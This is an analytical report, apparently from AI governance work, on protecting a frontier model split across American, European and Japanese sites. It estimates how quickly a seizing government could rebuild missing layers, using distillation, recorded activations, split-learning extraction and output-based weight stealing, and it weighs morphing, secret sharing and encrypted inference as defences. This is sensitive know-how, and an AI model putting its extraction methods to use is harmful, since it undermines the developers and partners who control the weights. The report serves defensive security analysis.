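Martic and colleagues conclude that full recovery takes about 40% as much training as the original model in many settings, and lower levels of performance can often be reached much faster. They describe their results as upper bounds because they tried only a few methods and think much faster ones probably exist.

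For the image networks, the 40% may depend more on the training schedule than on the missing layer. Engineers usually start training with large adjustments to the weights and cut their size at fixed points, and the error tends to drop sharply after each cut. AlexNet's first cut came after 60,000 steps in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. At α = 0.9, recovery took exactly 50% of the original training whichever layer was missing, which matches the ratio of those two numbers. ResNet50's only cut in retraining came after 20,000 steps, a third of the 60,000-step run, and full recovery took 34% to 36% whichever layer was missing. An earlier cut might well have produced a lower figure.

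The size of the missing part made little difference to completion cost, which did not differ significantly between an AlexNet with about 55 million weights and one with about 7 million. The same was true within a single network, A3C.

| Part of A3C reset | Share of weights | Cost when retraining everything | Cost when retraining only that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image-processing layer | 0.6% | 92% | 66% |
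| Second image-processing layer | 2.6% | 65% | 47% |
| Third image-processing layer | 2.9% | 39% | 42% |
| Large middle layer | 93% | 33% | 42% |
| Output that chooses the move | 0.7% | 29% | 39% |
| Output that predicts the score | 0.04% | 11% | 25% |

The first layer holds less than 1% of the weights but took the most training to restore. All the later layers depend on its output, so when its weights are random, they receive meaningless input. Martic and colleagues suggest that the later layers might then learn the wrong corrections, which would slow retraining.

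The location of the missing layer mattered less in ResNet50, because its layers add their results to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it, which spreads the network's knowledge more evenly. Layers in language models also add to a running list, which is a reason to expect that a single missing layer would be fairly easy to patch.

In both image networks, retraining only the missing layer never restored full performance within the length of the original training run. A party that seized part of a model and wanted its full performance would therefore probably also have to adjust the weights it already held.

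The game-playing networks were harder to complete because they learn from their own play. A network with a missing layer plays badly, so it has to rediscover the useful situations before it can learn from them. Rainbow stores its last million moves, and when the researchers let the damaged network learn from the finished network's moves, the training needed for full recovery fell from about 70% to between 39% and 52%.

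All these experiments removed one layer or a small block from a network with millions of weights. In the running example, whoever seizes the western European site lacks forty of the sixty layers of a trillion-weight model, so the 40% figure is at best a starting point.

### Removing or resetting a single layer of a language model

*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports experiments that reset the twelve layers of BERT, an early language model from Google, one at a time and then trained the damaged model on three language tasks. The resets made little difference, except that losing the first layer hurt the result on one task. The paper suggests that neighbouring layers may hold overlapping information, and that the intact layers on either side may guide the new one by fixing what it receives and must pass on. This guidance would help much less with a gap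 of twenty consecutive layers, because only the layers at its edges would have a trained neighbour.

A few layers can matter far more than the rest. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing each of the 30 layers of a model with 135 million weights, one at a time and without retraining. Removing layer 11 increased the model's perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens it is effectively choosing among) by 63,419%, while removing layer 17 lowered it slightly. Eight layers were critical, including layers 1 and 2 and a core from 8 to 11, and 21 made little or no difference.

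If partners split this model into three blocks of ten layers, the last site would hold at most two of the eight critical layers, so the three blocks may differ greatly in value. But these figures measure the damage before any retraining, and a layer whose loss does great damage may still be quick to retrain.

### Hiding layers from an attacker

A company that installs its model on a customer's machines has a similar problem to the partners, because it wants to hold back enough of the model that the customer can't copy it. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested which layers to hold back, on models of up to 70 billion weights. The attacker knew the model's design and all the visible weights, and could query the complete model. The attacker filled the hidden layers with random numbers, then trained the resulting model on 51,000 examples of the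 complete model's answers, a technique called distillation.

The table shows the scores of the rebuilt Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, on five tests as a share of the original model's scores. In the middle column, the researchers hid only the first few layers, which hold at most 2.5% of the weights.

| Test | Last layer hidden | First layers hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
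| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 98% | 31% | 32% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 97% | 37% | 37% |
| Trivia questions | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all sixteen tests | 78% | 22% | 23% |

An attacker with more than 97% of the weights did no better than an attacker with none, as long as the missing weights were the first ones in the model. The scores of about a third on multiple-choice tests mostly reflect guessing.

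The last layer is easy to rebuild because the attacker can calculate exactly what goes into it and can see roughly what should come out. When the first layers are missing, the training signal has to pass back through the whole model to reach them. Huang and colleagues also proved that in an idealised, infinitely deep model, a badly rebuilt layer before a certain depth makes the outputs for all tokens collapse into multiples of one another. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, hiding any one layer up to about the fourteenth of 32 protected the model. In Phi-2, a smaller Microsoft model, only hiding the first layers worked, and in OPT-350M, which is smaller still, hiding the middle layers gave the best protection.

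These results show that attacks that use very little compute fail. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 500,000 examples, the average score of the 7-billion-weight model with its first layers hidden rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%. But assuming 200 tokens per example, that is 100 million tokens, which the large training cluster in the last section would process in about a second. A government could therefore run an attack millions of times larger.

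The partners can still use the finding to decide who gets which layers. If they fear one host more than the others, they should not give it the start of the model. In the running example the American site holds layers 1 to 20, which suits partners who fear a seizure in Europe or Japan but not those who fear an American defection.

Some designs leave the whole model on the customer's ordinary chips in scrambled form and keep only the unscrambling secrets in a trusted execution environment. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how to break one such design without retraining. The attack recovered the secrets for a layer of an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes.

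### Longer gaps and better starting points

Engineers who train models on unreliable machines sometimes lose a whole block of layers. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) replace the lost block with a weighted average of the blocks before and after it, then continue training. They tested models of 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, where each block had a 5% to 16% chance of failing every hour. At 5% and 10%, their method was faster overall than restoring saved copies or having neighbouring machines duplicate each other's work. In a test on a 500-million-weight model, copying the previous block worked much better than starting from random numbers, and averaging worked better still.

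A party that seized part of the model could use the same method if it held layers on both sides of the gap. A coalition of the American and Japanese sites could initialize the missing layers 21 to 40 with an average of its own layers. The European site alone could not do this, because it holds layers on only one side of each gap. Blagoev and colleagues also found that the first and last blocks are hard to replace with a copy of a neighbouring block, because they do different work from the others.

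They solved that problem by swapping the order of the first two blocks, and of the last two, in half of the training batches, so that each block learns to do part of its neighbour's computation. A partnership might like this design because it would help the project recover from an accident at one site, but it would also make it easier for a coalition to rebuild the missing shard. Martic and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that designers could deliberately make completion easy for robustness or hard for security. A computer can measure completion cost automatically, so it could also search for designs that make the cost high.

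Starting with trained layers gives a model a head start, but it may not last. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) compares two models that run some of their layers repeatedly. One began with layers from Meta's Llama and the other with random weights. After 120 billion tokens of training, the one with Llama layers was clearly better. Extending their training curves suggests that the model that began with random weights would catch up after about 950 billion tokens, and the researchers think the true number is higher.

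For a developer planning to train on 30 trillion tokens, 950 billion tokens is about 3% of the run. If a seized shard helped for only that long, completing the model would take nearly as much compute as starting again. The comparison is loose because the researchers used the Llama layers for a new purpose and did not try to restore the original Llama.

Models that have lost experts throughout seem to need much less training to repair, since Jha quickly recovered half of the lost coding score. Shards that fit together badly take a lot of training to repair. Long and colleagues needed at least 60% of the original training tokens to repair a model assembled from shards of different dates. None of these studies tested the case that matters most for a split between countries, a large language model missing a third or two thirds of its layers in consecutive blocks.

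### How long a seized site would need

The completion cost gives a waiting time once it is combined with the size of the original training run and the speed of the seized machines:

t = h × C / F

Here h is the completion cost, C is the computation used in the original training, and F is the site's effective training speed, meaning the speed its chips achieve in practice, which is well below their rated speed.

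Suppose the original training took 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the seized site trains at 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the speed of the 100,000 H100s in the last section. Training from scratch would take 145 days. With h = 0.4, the value for full recovery in many of the 2018 experiments, rebuilding takes about 58 days. With h = 0.05, which is in the range of ResNet50's partial recovery, it takes about 7 days.

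Dividing the compute lengthens the wait in proportion, so a site with a third of the machines needs three times as long. The table applies the formula to sites of different sizes and to RAND's estimates of all the working AI chips in Europe and the United States at the start of 2026. All the figures assume the chips reach 40% of their rated speed.

| Chips used (H100s or equivalent) | From scratch | h = 0.4 | h = 0.05 |
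|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, all of the project's chips | 145 days | 58 days | 7 days |
| 50,000, half | 289 days | 116 days | 14 days |
| 33,000, a third | 434 days | 174 days | 22 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 16 years | 2 years |
| 123,000, all of Europe's | 118 days | 47 days | 6 days |
| 1.4 million, all of the United States' | 10 days | 4 days | 12 hours |

No government could use every chip in its country for one training run, and the chips are not all in one place. But even a tenth of America's chips would rebuild the model in about six weeks at h = 0.4. Splitting the weights therefore slows the United States little more than dividing the machines does. The United States could also train a similar model from scratch in about the time a European host would need to complete one from its share of the weights.

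The formula is just as sensitive to C as to h. In the last section, the partners trained the assumed model on 30 trillion tokens, which takes only 9 × 10^24 operations because the model uses 50 billion weights per token. A site with 100,000 H100s could rebuild the missing part in about a day at h = 0.4 and in three hours at h = 0.05. Training reaches 5 × 10^26 operations only if the partners use much more text, a larger model or long reinforcement learning. Splitting raw weights gives real protection only if the model took a very large amount of compute to train.

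The other partners would be rebuilding too, because under a unanimous rule they lose their service when a site is seized. In the running example, the two remaining sites have 40 of the 60 layers and, if all three sites are equal, twice as many chips as the seizing party. If both sides needed the same amount of compute to complete the model, the partners would take 87 days and the seizing party 174 (arithmetic on assumed values). Having more of the layers might shorten the partners' time further. But to rebuild, they would have to pool their shards and build a complete model in one place, which the split was meant to prevent.

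### What would shorten the wait

The model's old conversations would help a seizing party much as Rainbow's stored moves helped that network. With transcripts of the finished model's successful attempts, the party could skip much of the reinforcement learning and train directly on good answers.

The American site could save whole conversations and the Japanese site could save the answers, but the European site receives no text unless the partners use the form of compression that requires it. A host government could also collect answers as an ordinary customer, long before a seizure. The partners can reduce these risks by deleting transcripts early and limiting how much any one customer can ask, though both measures would make the service less useful.

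Only the American and Japanese sites need the training text, so only they could keep a copy. Without it, the European site would probably need more training to rebuild the missing layers than Martic and colleagues measured. They also mention that an attacker might slip its own data into the joint training, or have recorded activations from earlier use, which could make the missing layers easier to learn.

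Better training methods shorten the rebuilding time even if the shard is of no use. If the computation needed to reach the same performance halves every year, the 58-day estimate would fall to about 14 days two years after the original training. The seizing party would probably also have faster chips. An old split model therefore loses its protection unless the partners keep improving it, so that whatever a seizing party rebuilds is already out of date.

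A coalition just below the threshold of a k-of-n rule might not have to wait at all, since it may hold nearly all the weights.

### Using an open-weight model instead

Instead of rebuilding the partnership's model, a government that wants a powerful model can download the weights of Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 or another open model and run them on the seized machines the same day. The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, so if the partnership trains a frontier model, the split protects only that model's lead over open ones.

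If open models will catch up with the split model before a rebuild finishes, the seizing party would do better to wait. With a third of the project's chips and h = 0.4, the rebuild takes nearly six months. It would then be worthwhile if the split model leads open models by two years, but not if the lead is six months or less.

The seizing party could instead use the time to improve an open model. The 58-day rebuild on 100,000 H100s would use about 18 times as much computing as Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4, even if Mistral used all 3,800 of its chips and each did the work of four H100s (calculated from assumed values). Improving an open model is also less risky than rebuilding a missing part, because the open model works throughout and the engineers can stop whenever it is good enough.

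Open models are a much poorer substitute in the case that MacAskill worries about. If the project has just created AGI, its model may have abilities that no open model has and that further training of an open model might not produce. A government would then have a strong reason to pay the full completion cost, even at h = 1, since it would at least know from the shard and the design that the goal was reachable and what sort of model had reached it.

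## What each site can record while the system runs

A government could start preparing years before it seizes a site, by recording the activations that pass through the site in normal operation and using them to train a replacement for its partners' layers. Recording only requires copying traffic inside the site's own network, so the other partners would probably never notice. The waiting times in the last section assume that the government starts preparing on the day it seizes the site.

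### What each site sees

Suppose first that two sites share the model, with layers 1 to 30 in America and layers 31 to 60 in Europe. The American site computes the activations that go into Europe's layers and receives the token that comes out. The European site receives the activations from America's layers and picks each new token, so it has all the text that America's layers read except the user's prompt. Each site can therefore collect matched pairs of inputs to the other site's layers and the outputs they produced. Each site has to keep whole conversations in order, because every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens.

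Adding a third site keeps any one site from recording most of these pairs. In the running example, America sees the input to Europe's layers and Japan sees their output, so the two would have to pool their recordings to get matched pairs for layers 21 to 40. Europe sees the output of America's layers and the input to Japan's, but no text. America still sees both the input to layer 21 and the final token, but it would have to imitate forty layers at once with only a token as the target.

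The other sites may also be able to recover the prompt. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack in which a server that follows all the rules searches for the text that would have produced the activations it received. The attacker needs the weights of the layers before the cut, which the European site lacks under a unanimous rule. Under the 2-of-3 layout, Japan has a copy of layers 1 to 20 and could try the attack on any activations Europe sent it.

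At 16 kilobytes per token, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The table is for a service that processes 100,000 tokens per second. In the third column, the partners use the compression from the training section, which sends 82 numbers per token instead of 8,192. All figures are calculated from assumed values.

| Tokens recorded | Storage for one border | Storage with compressed traffic | Time to collect |
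|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 TB | 0.16 TB | 2.8 hours |
| 50 billion | 820 TB | 8 TB | 6 days |
| 1 trillion | 16,000 TB | 160 TB | 116 days |

Compressing the traffic to save bandwidth would thus also make it a hundred times cheaper to record.

### Why one block is easier to learn than a whole model

Someone who imitates a whole model from its text inputs and outputs has a single token as the target for each step, and the training signal has to pass back through every layer. Someone with matched input and output activations for one block has 8,192 target numbers for each token, and the signal passes back through only that block. The inputs are also the original model's own activations, so they don't contain the errors that a half-trained copy of the earlier layers would introduce.

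NVIDIA uses this effect to make models cheaper to run. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, replaced layers of Llama 3.1 70B with slimmer ones. They fed the original's activations into each new layer and trained it to match the original layer's output. Their measure of error was

L = MSE(o_p, o_c) / MSE(o_p, 0)

where o_p is the output of the original layer, o_c the output of the replacement, and MSE the average squared difference between the two. A perfect copy scores 0, and a layer that outputs only zeros scores 1. This stage took about a billion tokens, and the researchers found it simpler and more stable than training a whole model. They then trained the reassembled model as a whole. The complete process used at most 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original Llama, and the result kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on benchmarks. They did not need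 Llama's training data.

A site working from recordings would have a harder job than Bercovich and colleagues, who could read the original's activations after every layer and started each replacement from the original's weights with the less useful parts removed. The site would see activations only at the borders and would have to train twenty layers from random weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert also processes only a small share of the tokens, so a billion tokens would provide far fewer examples for most of the weights.

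Nobody has published how many recorded tokens it would take to replace twenty layers of a trillion-weight model. If a trillion were enough, compute would not be the obstacle. Training twenty layers with one pass over those tokens would take about 10^23 operations, or three days on 1,000 H100s (calculated from assumed values). Without recordings, the same chips would need 16 years to rebuild the missing part, assuming the completion cost of 0.4 from the last section.

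### Attacks on split-learning partners

The closest measurements come from split learning, in which a client trains the first layers of a network and a server trains the rest. The two exchange activations and gradients, as the national sites would in joint training. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tested whether a dishonest client could build a substitute for the server's layers. They used VGG-11, an 11-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 91.9% accuracy. The client knew its own layers and the design of the server's, and it received gradients from the server but no predictions.

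The table shows the rebuilt network's accuracy, in percent, when the server's layers no longer changed. Training a whole new network on the same 1,000 photographs gave 49.6%.

| Layers hidden | Attacker has 1,000 training photographs | Attacker has no photographs, only gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 83.5 |
| 8 | 70.3 | 35.5 |

The attack with photographs did not use the gradients. It trained new layers on top of the client's own, so the middle column measures how useful a shard is as a starting point. The last column shows how much the exchanged traffic helps an attacker with no data, which was a lot when five layers were missing and very little when eight were.

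The gradients were much less useful while the network was still being trained. With five layers hidden, the attack without photographs reached only 36%, because the same input produced different gradients as the server's layers changed. Partners could make old recordings less useful in the same way by continuing to train their model, but a finished model gives consistent outputs for as long as it is in use.

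The attacks also worked less well on harder problems. With five layers hidden, accuracy fell more than 20 points short on photographs in a hundred categories. ResNet-20, whose layers add to a running list of numbers as a language model's do, was harder to attack than VGG-11. But when Li and colleagues let the attacker see the server's predictions, older methods copied even large hidden parts with very high accuracy. A two-site chain is similar, because the American site sees every token that the European site picks.

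The server can also attack the client. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) found in *UnSplit* that a server knowing only the design of the client's layers could recover the client's inputs and obtain a working imitation of those layers, without the client detecting it. In another attack, which *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) calls functionality stealing, the server does not know the design and trains its imitation with a small public dataset.

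These attacks only require a partner to watch, but a partner can also interfere during joint training. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes servers that tamper with the gradients they send back so that the client's layers learn to produce activations that make private data easy for the server to recover. A government could do something similar whenever the partners updated their model together, though its own layers would have to keep performing well enough to avoid suspicion.

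All of the published success rates here come from networks far smaller than the one in the running example. They are evidence that a partner with good records can replace a few missing layers with little effort. They are little evidence about a gap of twenty layers, though the drop in success between five and eight hidden layers is a reason to expect that larger gaps are harder to fill.

### What the model's outputs reveal

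A customer of an AI service sees less than a partner does, but even a customer can recover some of the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could steal a commercial model's final matrix with a limited number of queries. The attack exploits the final multiplication, which in the assumed model turns 8,192 activations into perhaps 100,000 scores. The scores can therefore vary in only 8,192 independent ways, and an outsider who collects enough score lists can work out both that number and, up to a change of basis, the matrix.

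With the running example's assumed values, the final matrix works out to about 0.8 billion weights, less than a thousandth of the model. The Japanese site can avoid this leak by sending back the chosen token without its probabilities.

Later theory covers weights deeper inside the model, but only for simple designs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights, which control how a model mixes in earlier tokens, from outputs alone. Its analysis covers a simplified setting and, according to its impact statement, has no immediate practical use. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a method for rebuilding a complete one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, from exact outputs, whereas real services round their outputs and real models have dozens of layers.

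*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for networks with smooth activation functions, 2q + 1 randomly chosen inputs are enough to identify a network with q weights from its outputs. If the observer also sees the activations after every layer, a simple layered network requires only slightly more inputs than its widest layer has neurons, because each layer becomes a separate set of linear equations that the observer can solve directly.

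A proof for stacks of attention layers shows that d(2h + 1) + 1 well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the network, where d is the width and h the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the mixing step). With a width of 8,192 and an assumed 64 heads, that is about a million inputs of up to 129 tokens each, whereas 2q + 1 would be tens of billions for 60 such layers (calculated from assumed values). The national sites fall between the two cases, because they see activations only once every twenty layers. The proof also leaves out the experts, which hold nearly all the weights, and it doesn't provide a practical way to calculate the weights.

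### Morphing

One proposed defence is morphing, which repeatedly changes the shards so that copied ones go out of date. Long and colleagues designed it for volunteers who train and run a model over the internet. Without it, a dishonest volunteer could join, copy one block of layers, leave, and rejoin under a new name until they had every block.

The method works at the border between two shards. Call the last matrix of the American shard V and the first matrix of the European shard U. The activations pass through V, cross the border and then pass through U. One change takes these steps:

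1. The American site generates a random invertible matrix T, with 8,192 rows and columns, and its inverse T⁻¹.
2. It sends the pair to the European site.
3. The American site replaces V with VT, and the European site replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both sites delete T and T⁻¹.

The model computes exactly what it did before, because T and T⁻¹ cancel:

(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

As a simplified example, suppose the American site starts doubling everything it sends and the European site starts halving everything it receives. Users would notice nothing, but a thief who copied the American shard before the change and the European shard after it would get activations half as large as they should be. With real matrices, the mismatch scrambles the activations instead of just scaling them. To join shards from different dates, the thief needs the product of all the matrices used in between, which Long and colleagues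 call the bridge matrix.

The designers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. These matrices are easy to invert and keep rounding errors small. Layers in a language model also add to a running list of numbers, which would otherwise carry old values around the changed matrices. The designers therefore put an extra matrix on that path to absorb the changes from both sides of the layer. A shard from the middle of the model then fits only if both of its neighbours date from the same time as it does.

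### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two open models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. With 32-bit weights, perplexity rose by less than 0.01. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors accumulated until the models became useless. They solved this by keeping a higher-precision master copy on disk, applying each change to that copy, and loading a rounded version onto the chips each time.

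Changing the shards every 30 seconds added 10% to memory use, as well as the small increases in traffic and delay given earlier. At that rate, 10,000 changes take only three and a half days. The paper's estimate of the rounding error grows in proportion to the number of changes, and at the assumed model's width it would still be below one part in a thousand after a year. Generating the random matrix takes most of the time. That work grows with the cube of the width, so each change would take about 64 times as long for the assumed model as for the 1-billion-weight model measured in the paper. The one-year error and the 64-fold increase are both calculated from assumed values. National sites don't join and leave the way volunteers do, so one change a day could be enough.

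Morphing also works during training, but it limits which training methods can be used. Adam, a widely used method, stores the squares of past gradients, and squaring loses the signs that the sites would need to convert them. Long and colleagues used a newer method called Muon, and their test models learned as well as unmorphed ones with orthogonal matrices.

The test behind the 60% retraining figure in the last section combined layers of the 1-billion-weight model from different dates. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a random network. Bringing that down to 20 took at least 60%, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

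Those percentages come from a model in which every border between layers was mismatched. A model split among three countries has only two borders. Long and colleagues don't report how much retraining so few mismatches would require, but they mention that the best settings were then closer to those for light fine-tuning, which suggests that less retraining is needed. *Keys in the Weights* (2025) also reports that two independently trained networks can be joined by training a small connector between them. Morphed shards should be easier to join, because the bridge matrix is an exact connector and the thief only has to find it. In the running example, the matrix has 67 million entries, compared with the model's trillion weights. The 60% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how much work morphing would add for a thief who held all three national shards.

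### Permanent neighbours

The design relies on the crowd of participants. A volunteer who controls a fraction p of the machines has roughly this chance of collecting a complete, usable set of S blocks over T changes, if the system keeps R copies of each block:

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

The formula includes a factor of 3 because a participant learns the matrices of the changes it takes part in, so it can line up blocks from three consecutive versions. Assuming 30 blocks, three copies of each, a thousandth of the machines and a million changes, the chance is below one in 10^55. With three national sites and one copy of each block, p is a third and 3pR equals 1, so the formula does not apply, because it assumes that 3pR is small. National sites also have no equivalent of the random assignments and waiting periods that keep volunteers from choosing their blocks, since each country keeps its place permanently.

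A permanent neighbour also sees every matrix at its border. Step 4 requires it to delete them, but nobody can check that it does. It doesn't need to store them all, because it can keep their running product as a single matrix. Long and colleagues point out that this product gives an exact way to undo the changes. With it, the site could convert years of recorded activations to a single basis and train on them as if the shards had never changed.

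How much each site could undo depends on its position:

- In a two-site chain, both sites know every matrix at the only border, so morphing gives neither any protection against the other.
- In the three-site example, Europe knows the matrices at both borders. If it obtained the American shard in March and the Japanese one in June, it could make them fit.
- America and Japan each know one border, so either would still be missing a bridge matrix if it copied the other two shards at different times.

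Hiding the matrices from the sites' staff would not solve this, because a site can usually calculate the matrix by comparing its own weights before and after a change, unless the weights are also hidden from it.

Recorded activations may also reveal the bridge matrix. If the same text passes through the model on two dates, the activations at a border differ only by that matrix, and anyone with both recordings may be able to work it out. Long and colleagues consider this impractical among volunteers, because the system sends texts to machines at random and compares the copies of each block. With one national site per block, there are no copies to compare, and any user can submit the same prompt twice.

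Morphing would still help against an outsider, such as the intelligence service of a fourth country, that steals shards one at a time and cannot see the traffic. It does not make a single seized shard less valuable, because its holder can train new neighbouring layers to fit it. Twenty trained layers are as good a starting point after ten thousand changes as before the first. Long and colleagues also assumed that most participants are honest, and they ran their experiments on a single machine, without testing leaks through timing or a real network.

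### Refreshing secret shares

Cryptographers solved a similar problem in the 1990s with proactive secret sharing, in which the parties regularly replace their shares with new ones that hide the same secret. A thief must steal enough shares to recover the secret between two refreshes, because shares from different periods do not combine.

The digits from the earlier example show how this works, if each of the three sites now holds one digit and all three are needed. The shares 4, 8 and 5 add up to 17, so the secret is the last digit, 7. To refresh the shares, the sites add random digits that sum to a multiple of ten, such as 2, 5 and 3. The new shares are 6, 3 and 8, which also add up to 17. Someone who stole the first share before the refresh and the other two after it has 4, 3 and 8, which add up to 15 and give 5 instead of 7. The sites can do this without a dealer. Each site makes up three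 random digits that sum to a multiple of ten, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. It then adds the digit it kept and the two it received to its old share. As long as the sites do not pool their digits, none can calculate how another site's share changed.

Refreshing therefore protects against the middle site as well. Europe knows only how its own share changed, so it can't use an American share from March with a Japanese one from June. A single share from any date also reveals nothing about the model, whereas a morphed shard is a working block of trained layers. Refreshing again depends on deletion, because if all three sites keep their old shares in backups, a thief can later collect a matching set.

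Refreshing the nine parts of a decryption key in MacAskill's plan requires sending very little data, since each part is only a few dozen bytes. To refresh shares of the weights themselves, each of three sites would send a terabyte to both partners, which takes under three minutes on a 100-gigabit line (calculated from assumed values). They could do this every night. But partners who run ordinary, readable layers of the model cannot refresh them this way, because those layers are not secret shares.

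## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared weights

Partners who want shares they can refresh have to run the model without any site holding readable weights. Two cryptographic methods allow this. In secure multiparty computation, several sites calculate together on random-looking shares. In homomorphic encryption, one site calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Either would leave anyone who seized a site with nothing to retrain from, but both are far slower than ordinary inference, and the best measurements come from models of about 8 billion weights.

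### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Suppose America and Europe each hold one share of every number and keep only the last two digits of any result. They could store the weight 7 as the shares 61 and 46, which add up to 107. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. Real systems work the same way with much longer numbers.

Adding two shared numbers takes no messages. Each site adds its own two shares, and the results are shares of the sum.

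Multiplying is harder. If the shares of the activation 3 are 88 and 15, the product is (61 + 46) × (88 + 15), which includes 61 × 15 and 46 × 88. In both of these, one factor is in America and the other in Europe, and the sites can't simply send each other their shares. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, needs a dealer who prepares random numbers in advance. To multiply a weight w by an activation x:

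1. The dealer picks two random numbers, a = 12 and b = 30, and calculates their product c, which ends in 60. It gives each site a share of all three.
2. Each site subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x, and sends the two results to the other site.
3. Both sites now know that w − a is 95 and x − b is 73 (negative results wrap round, so −5 becomes 95). They learn nothing about w or x from this, because only the dealer knows a and b.
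4. Each site uses its shares of a, b and c to calculate its share of the product from the formula below. Only one site adds the last term.

wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

| Number | True value | America's share | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 61 | 46 |
| Activation x | 3 | 88 | 15 |
| Sum w + x | 10 | 49 | 61 |
| Random a | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Random b | 30 | 18 | 12 |
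| Product c of a and b | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Product wx | 21 | 45 | 76 |

The sites need new random numbers for each multiplication. If they reused the random number *a* for two weights, the messages would reveal the difference between those weights.

One large matrix multiplication takes a single round of communication, because all its messages can travel together. Two consecutive layers need separate rounds, because the second works on the result of the first. The number of rounds therefore depends mainly on how many steps must run in sequence.

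Comparisons, such as finding the largest of several scores in a language model, take the most rounds because no site knows whether a shared number is positive or negative. The sites usually convert the number into shares of its binary digits and work through those. A newer technique, function secret sharing, needs fewer rounds because the dealer splits the calculation into two keys. The sites reveal the number with a random mask added, and each applies its key to the masked number without sending anything. The two results are shares of the answer. The keys are large, and each can be used only once.

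### Who holds the decryption key

Homomorphic encryption turns a list of numbers into a ciphertext, and adding or multiplying ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum or product. One site can therefore run the whole model alone, but somebody has to decrypt the answer, and a key that decrypts the answer also decrypts any weights encrypted with it. In the published language-model systems, the user has the key. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, encrypt the prompt but leave the weights readable on the server, and state that they do not protect the weights.

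Partners who fear a seizure would instead have to encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, an option Martic and colleagues mentioned in 2018. The host would run the model and the others would help decrypt each token. This works well with a rule such as requiring six of nine partners, because each partner needs only a small part of the key and the host needs only one reply from the others per token.

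The partners would have to check what they were decrypting, though. A dishonest host could send them a piece of the encrypted weights and claim it was the model's answer. Having a second site repeat each calculation would catch this but double the computation.

### What researchers have measured

Martic and colleagues proposed splitting readable weights in 2018 because the alternatives were too slow. They quoted an overhead of more than 1,000 times for each multiplication under homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times under multiparty computation, and concluded that neither could train large networks.

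Homomorphic encryption has since become much faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, in 25 seconds on one A100 chip, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system. The table shows the main results for larger models.

| System | Model | Who computes | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One server; the user has the key | 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100 |
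| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | One server; the user has the key | 22 seconds for a 128-token prompt on eight RTX PRO 6000 chips |
| *PUMA* (2023) | LLaMA, 7 billion | Three parties; any two can recover the weights | About five minutes per token |
| Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Two parties and a dealer, who must not collude | 6 to 11 seconds per pass over 16 to 64 tokens, with 83 to 160 gigabytes of one-time keys |

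Without encryption, an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would process the same 128-token prompt in about five milliseconds. The 95 seconds that You and colleagues measured on one H100 with homomorphic encryption is nearly 20,000 times longer (calculated from assumed values). Encrypting the weights as well would slow it further, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes an extra, computationally heavy step.

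In their multiparty computation results, Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they say otherwise, because they want to protect users' prompts. Their method can also work with secret-shared weights, which the partners would need. *PUMA* keeps both the weights and the activations secret-shared throughout, so it is closer to the partners' case but much slower.

Communication is the main bottleneck in many of these systems. *Comet* (2025) reports that with existing methods, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights took over an hour to generate 16 tokens on a five-gigabit connection, and communication took up more than 90% of that time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that the systems BOLT and Iron send about 60 and 285 gigabytes, respectively. In a test by Ma and colleagues, BOLT sent 58 gigabytes for a single pass through the small BERT model.

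Delivering the keys can take longer than using them. If the dealer is in Japan, sending 160 gigabytes of keys over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 seconds (calculated from the size and line speed), while the pass that uses them takes 11 seconds.

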